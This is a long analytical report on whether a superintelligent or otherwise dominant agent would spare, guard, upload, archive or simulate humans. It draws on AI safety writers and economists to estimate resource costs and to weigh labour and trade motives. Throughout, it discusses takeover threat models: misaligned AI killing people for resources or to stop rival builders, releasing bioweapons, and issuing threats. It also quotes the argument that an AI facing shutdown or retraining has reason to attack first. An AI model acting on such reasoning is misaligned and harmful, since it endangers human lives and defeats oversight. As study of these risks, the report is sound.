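# Why a powerful agent might preserve or simulate weaker agents

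## The question and the different ways of keeping an agent

Some agents may one day be so much more capable than others that they can decide whether the others survive. Writers on artificial intelligence usually have in mind a superintelligence, an agent much better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task, with humans as the weaker party. An advanced alien civilization that found Earth might have similar power over us, and our distant descendants might have it over people of the past whose minds they could recreate. Philosophers, AI researchers and at least one Victorian novelist have asked what such an agent would do with weaker ones. It could kill or ignore them. The question is why it might instead make the effort to keep them alive, watch them, store records of them or simulate them.

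In this report, a "powerful agent" can decide whether a "weaker agent" survives, and the weaker agent cannot prevent it. Most inequality between humans falls short of this, because the weaker side can usually hide, strike or find allies. Intelligence alone is not enough either, so a superintelligence that humans can still switch off is not yet a powerful agent.

An agent can have two kinds of reasons for keeping something. A farmer may keep a dog because it herds the sheep. The dog then has instrumental value, meaning that the farmer wants it as a means to something else, and this reason for feeding it disappears once the farmer sells the flock. Another farmer is fond of the dog and would feed it even if it did no work. For that farmer the dog has final value, the worth an agent gives to something for its own sake. Most real farmers probably have both kinds of reasons, and a powerful agent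 might too.

### The indifference argument

If neither kind of reason applies, the usual view in the AI literature is that the weaker agents die. Nate Soares (2023) gives a simple version of the argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* Suppose a superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. Suppose also that these goals include nothing about humans, for or against, and that it can meet them better with more energy and matter. It could then burn plants and animals for energy. The sun is a far richer source, but that doesn't protect them, because the AI can harvest both. It gains from harvesting the biosphere as long as this yields more energy than it uses.

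Soares recalls that burning a square meter of biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he does not vouch for the old calculation behind this figure. Extra energy early on would give an agent that wants to reach distant galaxies a faster start, so it could reach more of them before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. An AI that left every living thing untouched could still kill them all by enclosing the sun to capture its output, because the Earth would freeze.

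A superintelligence might also have reason to kill the people who had just built it, because they might build another that could be a real rival. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them forever while they tried to get around the monitoring.

A common reply is that humans have not killed all the cows. Soares answers that we keep cows partly because we cannot yet turn the same material into something more useful to us, and that cultured meat may change this. Horses lost their economic use when the automobile arrived, and their numbers fell sharply. The remaining horses survive because some people like having them around. Similarly, a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with humans once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

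Soares insists in the comments under the essay that his argument is about what an indifferent AI would do, not whether an AI would be indifferent. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment, but he doesn't argue for this in any depth in the essay.

For the argument to work, "indifferent" must also mean more than having no fondness for people, since an AI with no fondness for them might still have a use for them. One commenter on the essay suggested that humans could be valuable for trade and for science, and that the AI might be unsure how other powerful beings would respond to their destruction. The point about cows is a fair answer to the suggestion about trade, but it does little to answer the other two. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the same thread that sparing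 humans would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against it would matter more than those resources.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that if AIs held effectively all power, did not care about humans and had no outside incentive to spare them, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he puts the chance of human extinction, given a takeover by misaligned AI, at only about 25%, in large part because he expects AIs to have some motive for keeping humans. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether such a motive exists and how strong it would be.

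### Livestock and pets

The idea that machines might keep people is much older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". Butler proposed that machines evolve much as animals do, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection, and that people were creating their own successors. In time humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He expected that people would survive, even improve, and probably be better off domesticated than in their "present wild state".

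He said so because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them, bury their dead and above all deliver their young. They would therefore have the same reason to treat people well that a farmer has to look after livestock, though they could not kill and eat us as we do sheep. Butler thought this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without human help. He considered that day very remote but admitted that people would be delighted to bring it about. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. It is hard to say how much of the letter is a joke. Butler later recalled that it was the first part he wrote of *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872.

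By 1970 the dependence was no longer part of the scenario. Brad Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a magazine article about an early mobile robot, reported a conversation with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. It concerned a computer running a nation's economy or its nuclear defenses that came to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky warned that people who lost control to computers might never regain it, and would then live only as long as the computers allowed. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

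Butler's humans are working animals, so the machines have an instrumental reason to keep them. Minsky's humans do no work, so their survival depends on the machines liking them, or at least liking to have them around. Minsky gave no reason why the machines would, which is presumably why he spoke of luck. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Robert Sparrow, 2023) starts from Minsky's remark and argues that even the pets of kind owners are unfree.

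### What keeping an agent can mean

Livestock and pets are at least alive, but a powerful agent could also do things that fall somewhere between keeping others alive and destroying them. People who argue about whether humanity would "survive" often have different outcomes of this kind in mind.

| Outcome | What the powerful agent does | What happens to the existing individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | Takes its resources elsewhere and leaves the weaker agents their home and their affairs | They live on and govern themselves |
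| Reserve or shelter | Takes over most of their surroundings but maintains a protected place for them | They live on where it has put them |
| Pets | Keeps them for company or pleasure and manages their lives directly | They live on under its care |
| Emulation, or upload | Makes and runs a working digital copy of each particular brain | Their minds continue as software, if a copy counts as the same person |
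| Stored record | Saves brain scans, genomes or other traces and runs nothing | They are not conscious, though it may be possible to restore them |
| Later reconstruction | Rebuilds particular individuals from the traces it has | They die and, if the traces are good enough, live again |
| Simulation as a type | Simulates humans in general, copying no one in particular | They die, and other people of the same kind exist |
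| Facsimile | Makes new beings that resemble them, shaped to suit its own tastes | They die, and something like them exists |

"Preservation" means keeping particular existing agents alive, or keeping enough of them to restore them. Simulating agents only as a type, or making facsimiles of them, doesn't count. Whether a stored record counts depends on what it contains. A sufficiently detailed brain scan might be enough to bring a person back, but a genome could at best produce someone like that person's identical twin. A bank of genomes therefore keeps the species in some sense, but not its individual members.

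Some of these arrangements are hard to tell apart. An untouched Earth in a universe that otherwise belongs to an AI resembles a reserve, and one commenter on Soares's essay treated life in an alien zoo as pretty much equivalent to the AI taking everything else and leaving us alone. The difference is that people whom an AI has left alone can still change their own institutions and have as many children as they like, while in a zoo the keeper decides these things.

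The agent that keeps a weaker agent also need not be the one that cares about it. Soares grants that an AI might plausibly save human brain-states and sell them to aliens. The AI would then be storing humans only to sell them, and whether they were revived would depend on what an unknown buyer wanted.

A reason strong enough to secure one of these outcomes may be too weak to secure the next. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a very small motive to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while holding the humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as uploads, which would take even fewer resources. Either outcome could be described as "the AI keeps us alive", but most people who hope for survival are picturing something closer to the first row of the table.

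### Hard cases

Intuitions divide most sharply over uploading, since people disagree about whether a digital copy of someone's brain is that person. Greenblatt avoids this metaphysical question by leaving it to the individual. He counts an upload as a death unless the person consents to it or would be fine with it on reflection. That reflection covers what happens afterward, so an upload also counts as a death if the person strongly dislikes the life that follows.

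So if the same machine scans two people in the same hour, one can be counted as dead and the other as alive because they feel differently about being scanned. This makes more sense as a count of how many people suffer something they would regard as equivalent to dying than as a definition of death, and Greenblatt seems to use it that way. The same footnote also counts a change made without informed consent as death if it turns someone into an extremely different person or if the person would consider it about as bad as dying. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it highly. Everyone would then count as dead, even though their bodies would be healthy and the population unchanged.

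Greenblatt counts humans as extinct if every human is dead in this sense within 300 years of a takeover and because of it. He does not count people freely and knowingly turning themselves into something very unlike humans. He also sets aside cases in which the AI later simulates humans who do not causally descend from anyone now living. This exclusion is sensible when counting deaths, but it matters for other writers' hopes because it makes a future full of simulated humans compatible with the extinction of the real ones.

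Soares similarly declines to say that an AI "doesn't kill us" if it builds an optimized facsimile, though he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans. Christiano had offered as grounds for hope the analogy that people will pay to preserve the environment. Soares replied that people who set out to preserve nature with enough power might well make deep changes to it, ending the suffering of wild animals or adjusting the result to their own aesthetics. An AI that treated humanity the same way would end up with a version of humanity tuned to the AI's preferences.

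A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined a cruder version, in which the AI fills its computers with low-fidelity simulated humans who constantly praise its work. In both versions, an agent that is fond of human-like things has no particular reason to limit itself to the humans it already has when it could make others that suit it better.

Facsimiles can also replace the originals gradually, which makes it harder to say when anyone was lost. Wolves became lapdogs over many generations of breeding, and nobody ever swapped one animal for the other. A powerful agent that kept humans as pets and chose which of them had children could turn pets into facsimiles in the same way, and every individual along the line might live a full and pleasant life. Each of the original humans would be preserved in the sense defined above, but nothing much like them would remain at the end.

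*AI 2027*, a forecast in story form from April 2025, combines several of these outcomes. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese AIs with distorted goals jointly design a successor that nobody can check. In mid-2030 this successor decides that the remaining humans are too much of an obstacle to its factories and releases biological weapons. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". *AI 2027* adds in a footnote that this arguably means only a few people actually died.

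The doubt is reasonable. Nobody is running the scans at the time of storage, so the victims are recorded but not alive. Whether they have died for good depends on a decision that the AI has not yet made, and one of its two stated purposes, study, might not require waking anyone up. Greenblatt's test does not clearly settle the case, because it doesn't specify what the person should compare the outcome with. Plenty of people might choose poisoning and storage over permanent death, but hardly anyone would choose it over being left alone. Soares would call the event death without hesitation. He allows that "exotic afterlives" such as restoration by aliens are plausible, but sees no more need to mention them when warning of a lethal danger than a religious person has to mention heaven. Some of the disagreement between forecasts of extinction must come from whether they count such cases as death.

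In the same ending, facsimiles of humans live among the datacenters and laboratories on the Earth's surface by 2035. These bioengineered creatures are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit all day in office-like surroundings, watching readouts of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything, because this satisfies some of the AI's drives. A memory bank stores the genomes, and in some cases brain scans, of all the Earth's animals and plants, including humans.

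*AI 2027* is fiction and guesses at the motives of a mind that does not exist, but it usefully separates an AI's liking for human approval from its interest in humans as data. The AI satisfies whatever liking it has for approval through the human-like creatures, who supply it more reliably than people would. Its interest in actual humans is mainly as data. An AI can therefore value something human-like for its own sake and still do no more for existing humans than archive them.

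To assess any proposed reason for keeping weaker agents, we therefore need to know which of the outcomes in the table it favors and how long it lasts. Understanding human brains may require only the scans, and a facsimile may satisfy a wish for company better than the people themselves would. Butler's machines need people only until the machines can reproduce on their own, and a researcher needs a specimen only until the research is finished. A superintelligence might last for millions of years, so a reason that holds for a century would protect humans only at the beginning.

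## What sparing weaker agents would cost

Keeping weaker agents takes some share, c, of a powerful agent's resources. Let v be the largest share it would give up to keep them, counting both their instrumental and their final value to it. It spares them if v is greater than c. If c is one part in a billion, a v of two parts in a billion is enough, but if v is zero, any c above zero is too much. A small c therefore helps the weaker agents only if the powerful agent has some motive for keeping them, and most of the numbers below are estimates of how weak that motive could be and still be enough.

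### Sunlight and bodies

The easiest cost to calculate is sunlight. Suppose an AI builds a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures the Sun's whole output, but leaves a gap so that Earth still gets daylight. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disk of area πR². The share it intercepts is

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

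With R at 6.4 million meters and d at 150 billion meters, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, just under one part in two billion. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky treats this as the share of its solar energy that the AI would lose by leaving the gap. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also works.

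A powerful agent would give up far less energy by keeping humans alive than by letting sunlight keep reaching Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Civilization as a whole uses roughly ten times that, on the scale of 10¹³ watts, according to the researcher Carl Shulman in a podcast conversation with Wiblin.

| What the AI leaves or supplies | Power | Share of the sunlight reaching Earth | Share of the Sun's output |
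|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism of eight billion people | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 1 in 220,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Humanity's present energy use | about 10¹³ W | 1 in 17,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| All the sunlight Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | all of it | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The 800 gigawatts is a minimum. Crops store at most about 1% of the light that falls on them, so feeding everyone from farms would take about a hundred times that much power in sunlight. That is still less than a thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth.

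Sparing Earth looks like a larger sacrifice when measured in matter. Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that wanted rock and metal for its collectors would give up a good deal by leaving it whole. But people don't need a whole planet to live on, and for an AI that also means to use other stars, losing one planet would make little difference in the long run, though having to start later might make more.

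### Delay

An AI that takes over on Earth will probably build its first factories there, and nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. Extra heat equal to one percent of sunlight would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Industry would reach that point after seven or eight doublings of humanity's present energy use, and after about fourteen it would release as much heat as the Sun delivers. To keep Earth livable, the AI would have to limit industry on the ground and do the rest of its growing in space, which presumably takes longer to start. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calls this kind of climate damage a more important and more plausible threat than the Dyson sphere.

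Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by more like a month than a year, though this depends a lot on how quickly AI and industry grow. If takeoff is as fast as people at MIRI tend to expect, he thinks the delay would be hours or days. So sparing humans would delay the AI least in the scenario where they have the least chance of resisting. Greenblatt, in notes for Redwood Research, estimates a similar delay, probably under a month and very likely under a year.

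The loss from a month's delay depends on how much the AI could have done in that month. As Soares noted, the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. The farthest galaxies a probe could reach if it left today at nearly the speed of light are about 16 billion light-years away, measured in coordinates that expand with the universe, and this limit shrinks by about one light-year a year. Because volume is proportional to the cube of distance, the reachable volume shrinks by about three parts in 16 billion each year. A month's delay would put about one part in 60 billion of that volume out of reach.

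Delay is probably the larger loss for an AI that aims to expand to other galaxies. The one part in two billion for sunlight is a share of one star's output, while the one part in 60 billion for delay is a share of the reachable universe. The reachable universe contains billions of galaxies, so that share amounts to billions of stars.

Published estimates of what an AI would give up by sparing humans fall in the same range. Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion more resources. He equates a trillionth of humanity's resources with about $100 a year, which would make a billionth about $100,000. Greenblatt thinks the AIs would lose well under a billionth of their eventual resources to the delay, and that even preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth. Keeping humans only as uploads might take about a trillionth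 or less, since the AI could then use the planet as it liked. Keeping physical humans in shelters would take an amount between those two. These are all guesses about an industry nobody has seen, but even if the highest were a thousand times too low, the AI would give up only about a millionth of its resources.

At these prices, an AI whose v lies between a trillionth and a billionth might pay for uploads but not for a living Earth.

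### The billionaire and the $77

Some effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky replies that having vast resources doesn't make an agent willing to give up even a tiny share of them. His example is Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, taken from that fortune, would be $77.18, which Arnault won't give you even though he wouldn't notice the loss.

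The comparison shows that "the AI will spare us some" doesn't follow from "the AI will have plenty". An agent that has some use for Earth's sunlight elsewhere, and none for leaving it on Earth, does slightly better by taking it. Yudkowsky adds that if Arnault spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more things than that he could spend it on. So a particular favor isn't likely just because it would take a tiny share of an agent's resources.

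None of this shows whether the AI has a motive to spare weaker agents. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but says that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. He also points out that an AI wouldn't need a large solar system to keep people alive if it wanted to, since 800 gigawatts is a small fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth alone. The AI therefore hardly needs abundance to spare people if v is positive, and abundance gives it no reason to spare them if v is zero.

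Several readers thought Arnault was a poor example. He has given away about $100 million, so a prediction that someone so rich would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others objected that humanity is asking to keep what it already has, and that the AI would need to spare only one Earth, whereas Arnault could not give $77 to everyone who asked. These objections point to motives that an AI might have, but they don't show that abundance alone would lead it to spare us. An agent with no interest in us would have no more reason to forgo a gain than to give a gift of the same size. Whether AIs would have any such concern for humans is a separate dispute.

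The accelerationists might also reply that an AI need not want all the sunlight and could be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky thinks such an AI would not be the last. If OpenAI built a system that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, it would consider that a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, its competitors would carry on. He adds that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build helpers that aren't lazy.

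The point about companies holds only while companies can still build AIs. An easygoing AI that had already taken control could forbid anyone to build another, but it would have to make the effort, and so would every other AI with a share of the power. Greenblatt observes that if even some of the AIs want rapid industrial growth, it will happen unless they all coordinate or the others actively fight it. He also warns that AIs with no interest in such growth might kill people as a side effect of their other activities.

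### What could raise the cost

All the figures so far assume a patient AI with secure control. An AI that is impatient or lacks secure control can give up many orders of magnitude more by sparing weaker agents.

An agent that discounts the future loses more by waiting. If it discounts at a rate r per year, delaying everything it wants by a month reduces the total value by about r/12. At one percent a year, a modest rate for a human investor, that is about one part in 1,200, or nearly a million times the billionth that Greenblatt gives as an upper figure. Greenblatt accepts that a tiny motive may not be enough if the AI would lose much more than a millionth of the value from a month's delay. He is somewhat reassured by the thought that impatient AIs would be less interested in taking over, since much of the value would be gone by the time they finished, and more willing to make deals with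 humans. This is persuasive for very impatient AIs. But an AI with a discount rate of only about a thousandth of a percent a year would still lose a millionth of the value by waiting a month, and it would want to take over about as much as one that didn't discount at all.

A race between AIs can make even a patient agent hurry. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month. If one of them holds back for a month to protect Earth, its rival ends up twice as large, and if they later divide the universe in proportion to their size, the considerate one gets a third instead of a half. It loses a sixth of the universe by waiting a month, while a lone AI would lose only one part in 60 billion. If both agreed to wait, neither would lose anything to the other. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a few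 days' lead does little for AIs as a whole but can win one of them a much larger share. Soares replied that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If Soares is right, a race, which causes the largest loss of these conditions, is unlikely to last long.

The takeover itself is dangerous for similar reasons. An AI that isn't yet a powerful agent could lose. Suppose that avoiding mass killing would lower its chance of success from 90 to 89 percent. It would then give up more than a hundredth of everything it expected to gain. That is over ten million times as much as a billionth, and far too much for a very slight motive to outweigh. Christiano expects that a weak AI might also threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. Greenblatt adds that failed attempts along the way could kill many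 people, though he notes that an AI might do better by killing fewer, for instance if it needs human allies for a while.

Killing would also take effort and carry risks, which should be subtracted from c. One of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that an AI would have to fight the people it wanted to take apart, break whatever laws and norms were in force, and become the sort of agent that other AIs fear, all for atoms it could easily get elsewhere. The gain would be small. At about 500 megajoules each, all the human bodies on Earth contain as much chemical energy as sunlight brings to the planet in under half a minute. Another commenter answered that a sufficiently advanced AI could avoid a fight by releasing a virus or tiny machines that killed everyone before anyone could respond. The first commenter doubted that such weapons would arrive before people had developed defenses against them. If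 the AI already has the kind of power this report is about, human resistance matters little, and the remaining risk comes mostly from how other AIs would react.

An AI might also fail to spare humans for two reasons that have less to do with resources. It might care about Earth in particular, in which case other planets would be poor substitutes, however many there were. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn Earth into a giant datacenter. Or it might want humans to survive but never act on it. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely but possible, and observes that people and organizations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of what they do. Attending to such a priority can take more effort than it is worth, though an AI that was already planning a huge industrial expansion might handle it better.

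### Guarding the survivors

Soares argued that an AI would have a reason to kill people because they might build a rival and would be hard to monitor. Even a secure AI has this reason. But an AI that also has some reason to keep people alive will kill them to prevent a rival only if it values them less than the resources needed to guard them.

In the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman replied that guarding humans would take very few resources. The AI could assign each person several superintelligent police, who could also run the human habitat and its machinery. Shulman thinks their upkeep would not be large compared with the energy human bodies use, and the AI would only be making more copies of the guards and robots it had everywhere else.

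The arithmetic supports him even on harsher assumptions. Ten guards for each person, at 100 watts per guard, would need 8 × 10¹² watts, less than humanity uses now. At 10 kilowatts per guard, they would need 8 × 10¹⁴ watts, about two trillionths of the Sun's output and half a percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The remaining loss comes from the chance that the guards fail. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to well below one in a billion. Even if serious trouble meant losing everything, the expected loss would be under a billionth of its resources, which is no more than the top of his range for the other losses. The estimate depends on the AI being far ahead. An AI that has only just taken power and has few robots could face a much higher chance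 of failure, and killing or imprisoning people may then look safer to it than watching them.

Guarding people would also change the kind of survival they have. To be sure that nobody builds a rival, the AI would have to control computing hardware and probably most advanced research, so the people it guards would in effect be living in a reserve, even if they never left home. Stored brain scans need no guards, because a scanned person can't build anything while the scan isn't running.

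## Keeping weaker agents for labour and trade

The people an AI guards could also work for it. If their work is worth more to the AI than the resources they use, it has a reason to keep them even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. In 1863, Samuel Butler imagined machines that would keep people for this reason. Some economists and legal scholars think a version of this reason could protect people from a superintelligence.

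### While machines still need people

AIs depend on people to make their chips, maintain the buildings that house them and operate the power stations that supply their electricity. *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, describes the point at which this dependence would end. A population of AIs would be self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. It would need robots to repair the power stations, mine high-purity quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct new buildings for them. If AIs killed everyone before reaching this point, they would also destroy themselves.

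So even a wholly indifferent AI has a strong reason to keep some people alive for now. It has no similar reason to leave them free, and Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over and stay in control while people still did key physical jobs. It also needs only enough people to do the jobs that machines can't. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee guesses tens of millions or more (80 million would be about one percent of the people now alive), because someone would have to be at each remote mine and telephone pole for the one percent of the work that a robot couldn't manage.

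Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Lee points out that human hands are full of touch sensors and that a robot whose elbow wears out every week isn't worth having. He also thinks that if every semiconductor worker vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because much of what those workers know was never written down. Cotra replies that software probably limits today's robots more than their bodies do, and that companies will train AIs in this unwritten knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She adds that very capable AIs might bypass humanoid robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

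The AI could stop depending on human labour without doing anything hostile. Cotra expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own work as quickly as they can because automation will be faster and cheaper. Butler similarly expected people to be delighted to help machines reproduce.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard argument, dating back to David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century, that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The argument implies that an AI could gain from human work even once machines do every job better than people. Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

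| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Labor to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Labor to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Labor for 30 of each without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Labor for 30 of each with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but it could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog. Sylvania gives up only 1.5 buns for each hot dog, so it has a comparative advantage in hot dogs. Both countries gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, and Yudkowsky's example uses a price of two. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, and they exchange 15 hot dogs for 30 buns. Each country ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia works one hour less and Sylvania five hours less than if they had made everything themselves.

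The result holds no matter how far ahead Freedonia is, as long as its lead isn't equally large in both goods. A superintelligence could therefore gain from trading with people who are worse than it at everything.

But the theorem only compares trading with having no dealings at all. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) explains that the theorem assumes each side owns itself and can choose to be left alone. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he could still use comparative advantage to decide which country should make the wine and which the cloth, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on him. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* adds that the theorem doesn't rule out doing even better by killing the other party and taking its belongings. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Europeans in the Americas, who could profit more from the land than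 from the labour of the people living on it.

Hours of labor disappear when the worker dies, but energy doesn't, so the problem is easier to see in an example that measures inputs in joules. In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. If the person trades one cat video for two hamburgers, both gain. The person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But if the AI took the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 cat videos, and it would gain a thousand times the energy it saves by trading.

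A worker with a comparative advantage may still starve. In the same example, the AI would never give more than 20 joules for a cat video, and the person uses 10,000 to make one. The person can keep trading only if they have an independent supply of energy that the AI hasn't taken. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the general point that the theorem determines who should do which work but doesn't guarantee a wage that is enough to live on.

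*AGI will not make labor worthless* discusses three other arguments that human work will keep its value: people and AIs are imperfect substitutes, better technology and more capital will make human workers more productive, and humans will own the AIs and spend the proceeds on things that people make. These may be good reasons to expect decent wages in an economy that humans control. But humans would not own a powerful agent with its own goals, and the first two arguments don't show that it would gain more from employing people than from taking the resources they live on.

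Labor gives the AI a reason to keep a person only if what the person produces for it each year is worth more than what machines could produce with the same land, energy and materials, after subtracting the cost of switching to machines. Comparative advantage shows that the AI can do better by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but it doesn't compare trading with the person to replacing them.

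The tiny resource needs calculated in the last section don't make people worth keeping for labour, because L shrinks along with M. Eight billion people might use less than a billionth of an AI's energy, but their work would also be a negligible part of its output. The case for keeping people for labour depends on whether a person does more with the same resources than a machine would. The crops that feed one person need at least 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels could turn that sunlight into about 2 kilowatts of electricity, enough to run one or two powerful AI chips. Today a person can do a great deal that a couple of chips can't, but this would probably change if the chips ran a superintelligence that controlled good robots.

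### The economics of predation

Economists have long studied rulers and bandits who could take whatever they liked but often took less. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies their work to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. If humans can punish theft, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then considers three situations in which humans cannot punish theft, each meant to be worse for them than the one before.

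In the first, there are several AIs, each dominant in its own territory, and people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI can take everything at once, which gives it S now and a smaller amount, s, in each later period, because people have left. Or it can skim, taking T in every period and leaving enough that people stay. T lies between s and S. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the AI values something in the next period compared with having it now. Taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ) and skimming is worth T/(1 − δ), so the AI skims if

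δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S is 10, T is 4 and s is 2, for example, it skims as long as δ is at least 0.75.

In the second situation, people have nowhere to go. A single AI dominates them, but it expects to collect their output in the future too. If it takes everything, people have less reason to produce, and its later income falls to s. If it taxes them moderately, it gets T in every period, so the condition is the same as before. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting stake in a country's output has reason to limit what he takes. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

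The AI in the last situation has only one chance to take from people and no stake in their future. It would steal any surplus, so people produce only enough to live on, and the AI then gains less by stealing from them than by ignoring them. To get more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. It will pay if δ is at least I/E, where I is what it gets by ignoring people and E is what the delivered zinc is worth to it after it has paid. People deliver the zinc because otherwise the AI would take what little they have. Thompson bases this case on economist Peter Leeson's research into trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

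Thompson says that human welfare falls from one situation to the next. People who can flee lose part of their output but have some protection if the local AI becomes greedier. Trapped people depend entirely on the AI's patience. People facing the one-time raider have to live at subsistence level unless it agrees to pay them. The payoffs don't quite support this ranking. People whom the raider pays in advance receive the same payoff as in ordinary trade, the best in the model, while people whom the monopolist taxes lose something every period. The raider is worse for people mainly if it isn't patient enough to pay.

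Thompson concludes that full predation requires an impatient AI and humans who can neither punish it nor flee. This conclusion assumes that in each situation the AI loses income when people leave, lose heart or stop working, because no machines replace them. Thompson defends the assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than humans at making zinc might prefer to use its computing power for interstellar engineering and leave the zinc to them. This shows that the AI could have a use for human workers, but not that the land and energy they need would be better used on them than on machines.

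Suppose the AI could remove people and have machines produce zinc worth R in every later period. Taking everything would give it S now and R afterward. S is greater than T, so if R is at least as large as T, taking everything is better than taxing at every value of δ. Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but here it would make things worse for them. To receive R instead of T for the rest of its existence, a patient AI would even accept an initial loss while it built the machines. Rival AIs in the same position would have no reason to attract refugees, and people could put little pressure on any of them by threatening to stop working.

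Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI at the end. He suggests that it would have little reason to steal, and that if its industry harmed people, they might pay it to do less damage. But people would need something that the AI wanted and couldn't just take.

### Contracts with AIs

People and AIs that could both gain from trade may still fight because neither trusts the other. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes this likely. A company can switch off or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes, so the AI has reason to attack first, and humans who expect this have reason to attack before it does. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

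Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue over injuries. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack, but an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time and rely on receiving it. In their model, each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than it could have by attacking. Attacking is still the best response to an opponent who is about to attack, so Salib and Goldstein also value these rights as a way for humans to show that they intend to cooperate.

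They set aside that agents may value later gains less, saying that this would in general just mean more exchanges. That is true only if the AI is patient enough. If each exchange is worth δ times as much as the one before, all future exchanges together are worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, the AI could discount the future by about 20 percent a year and still prefer trade, but with one a year, it would have to discount by less than 0.06 percent.

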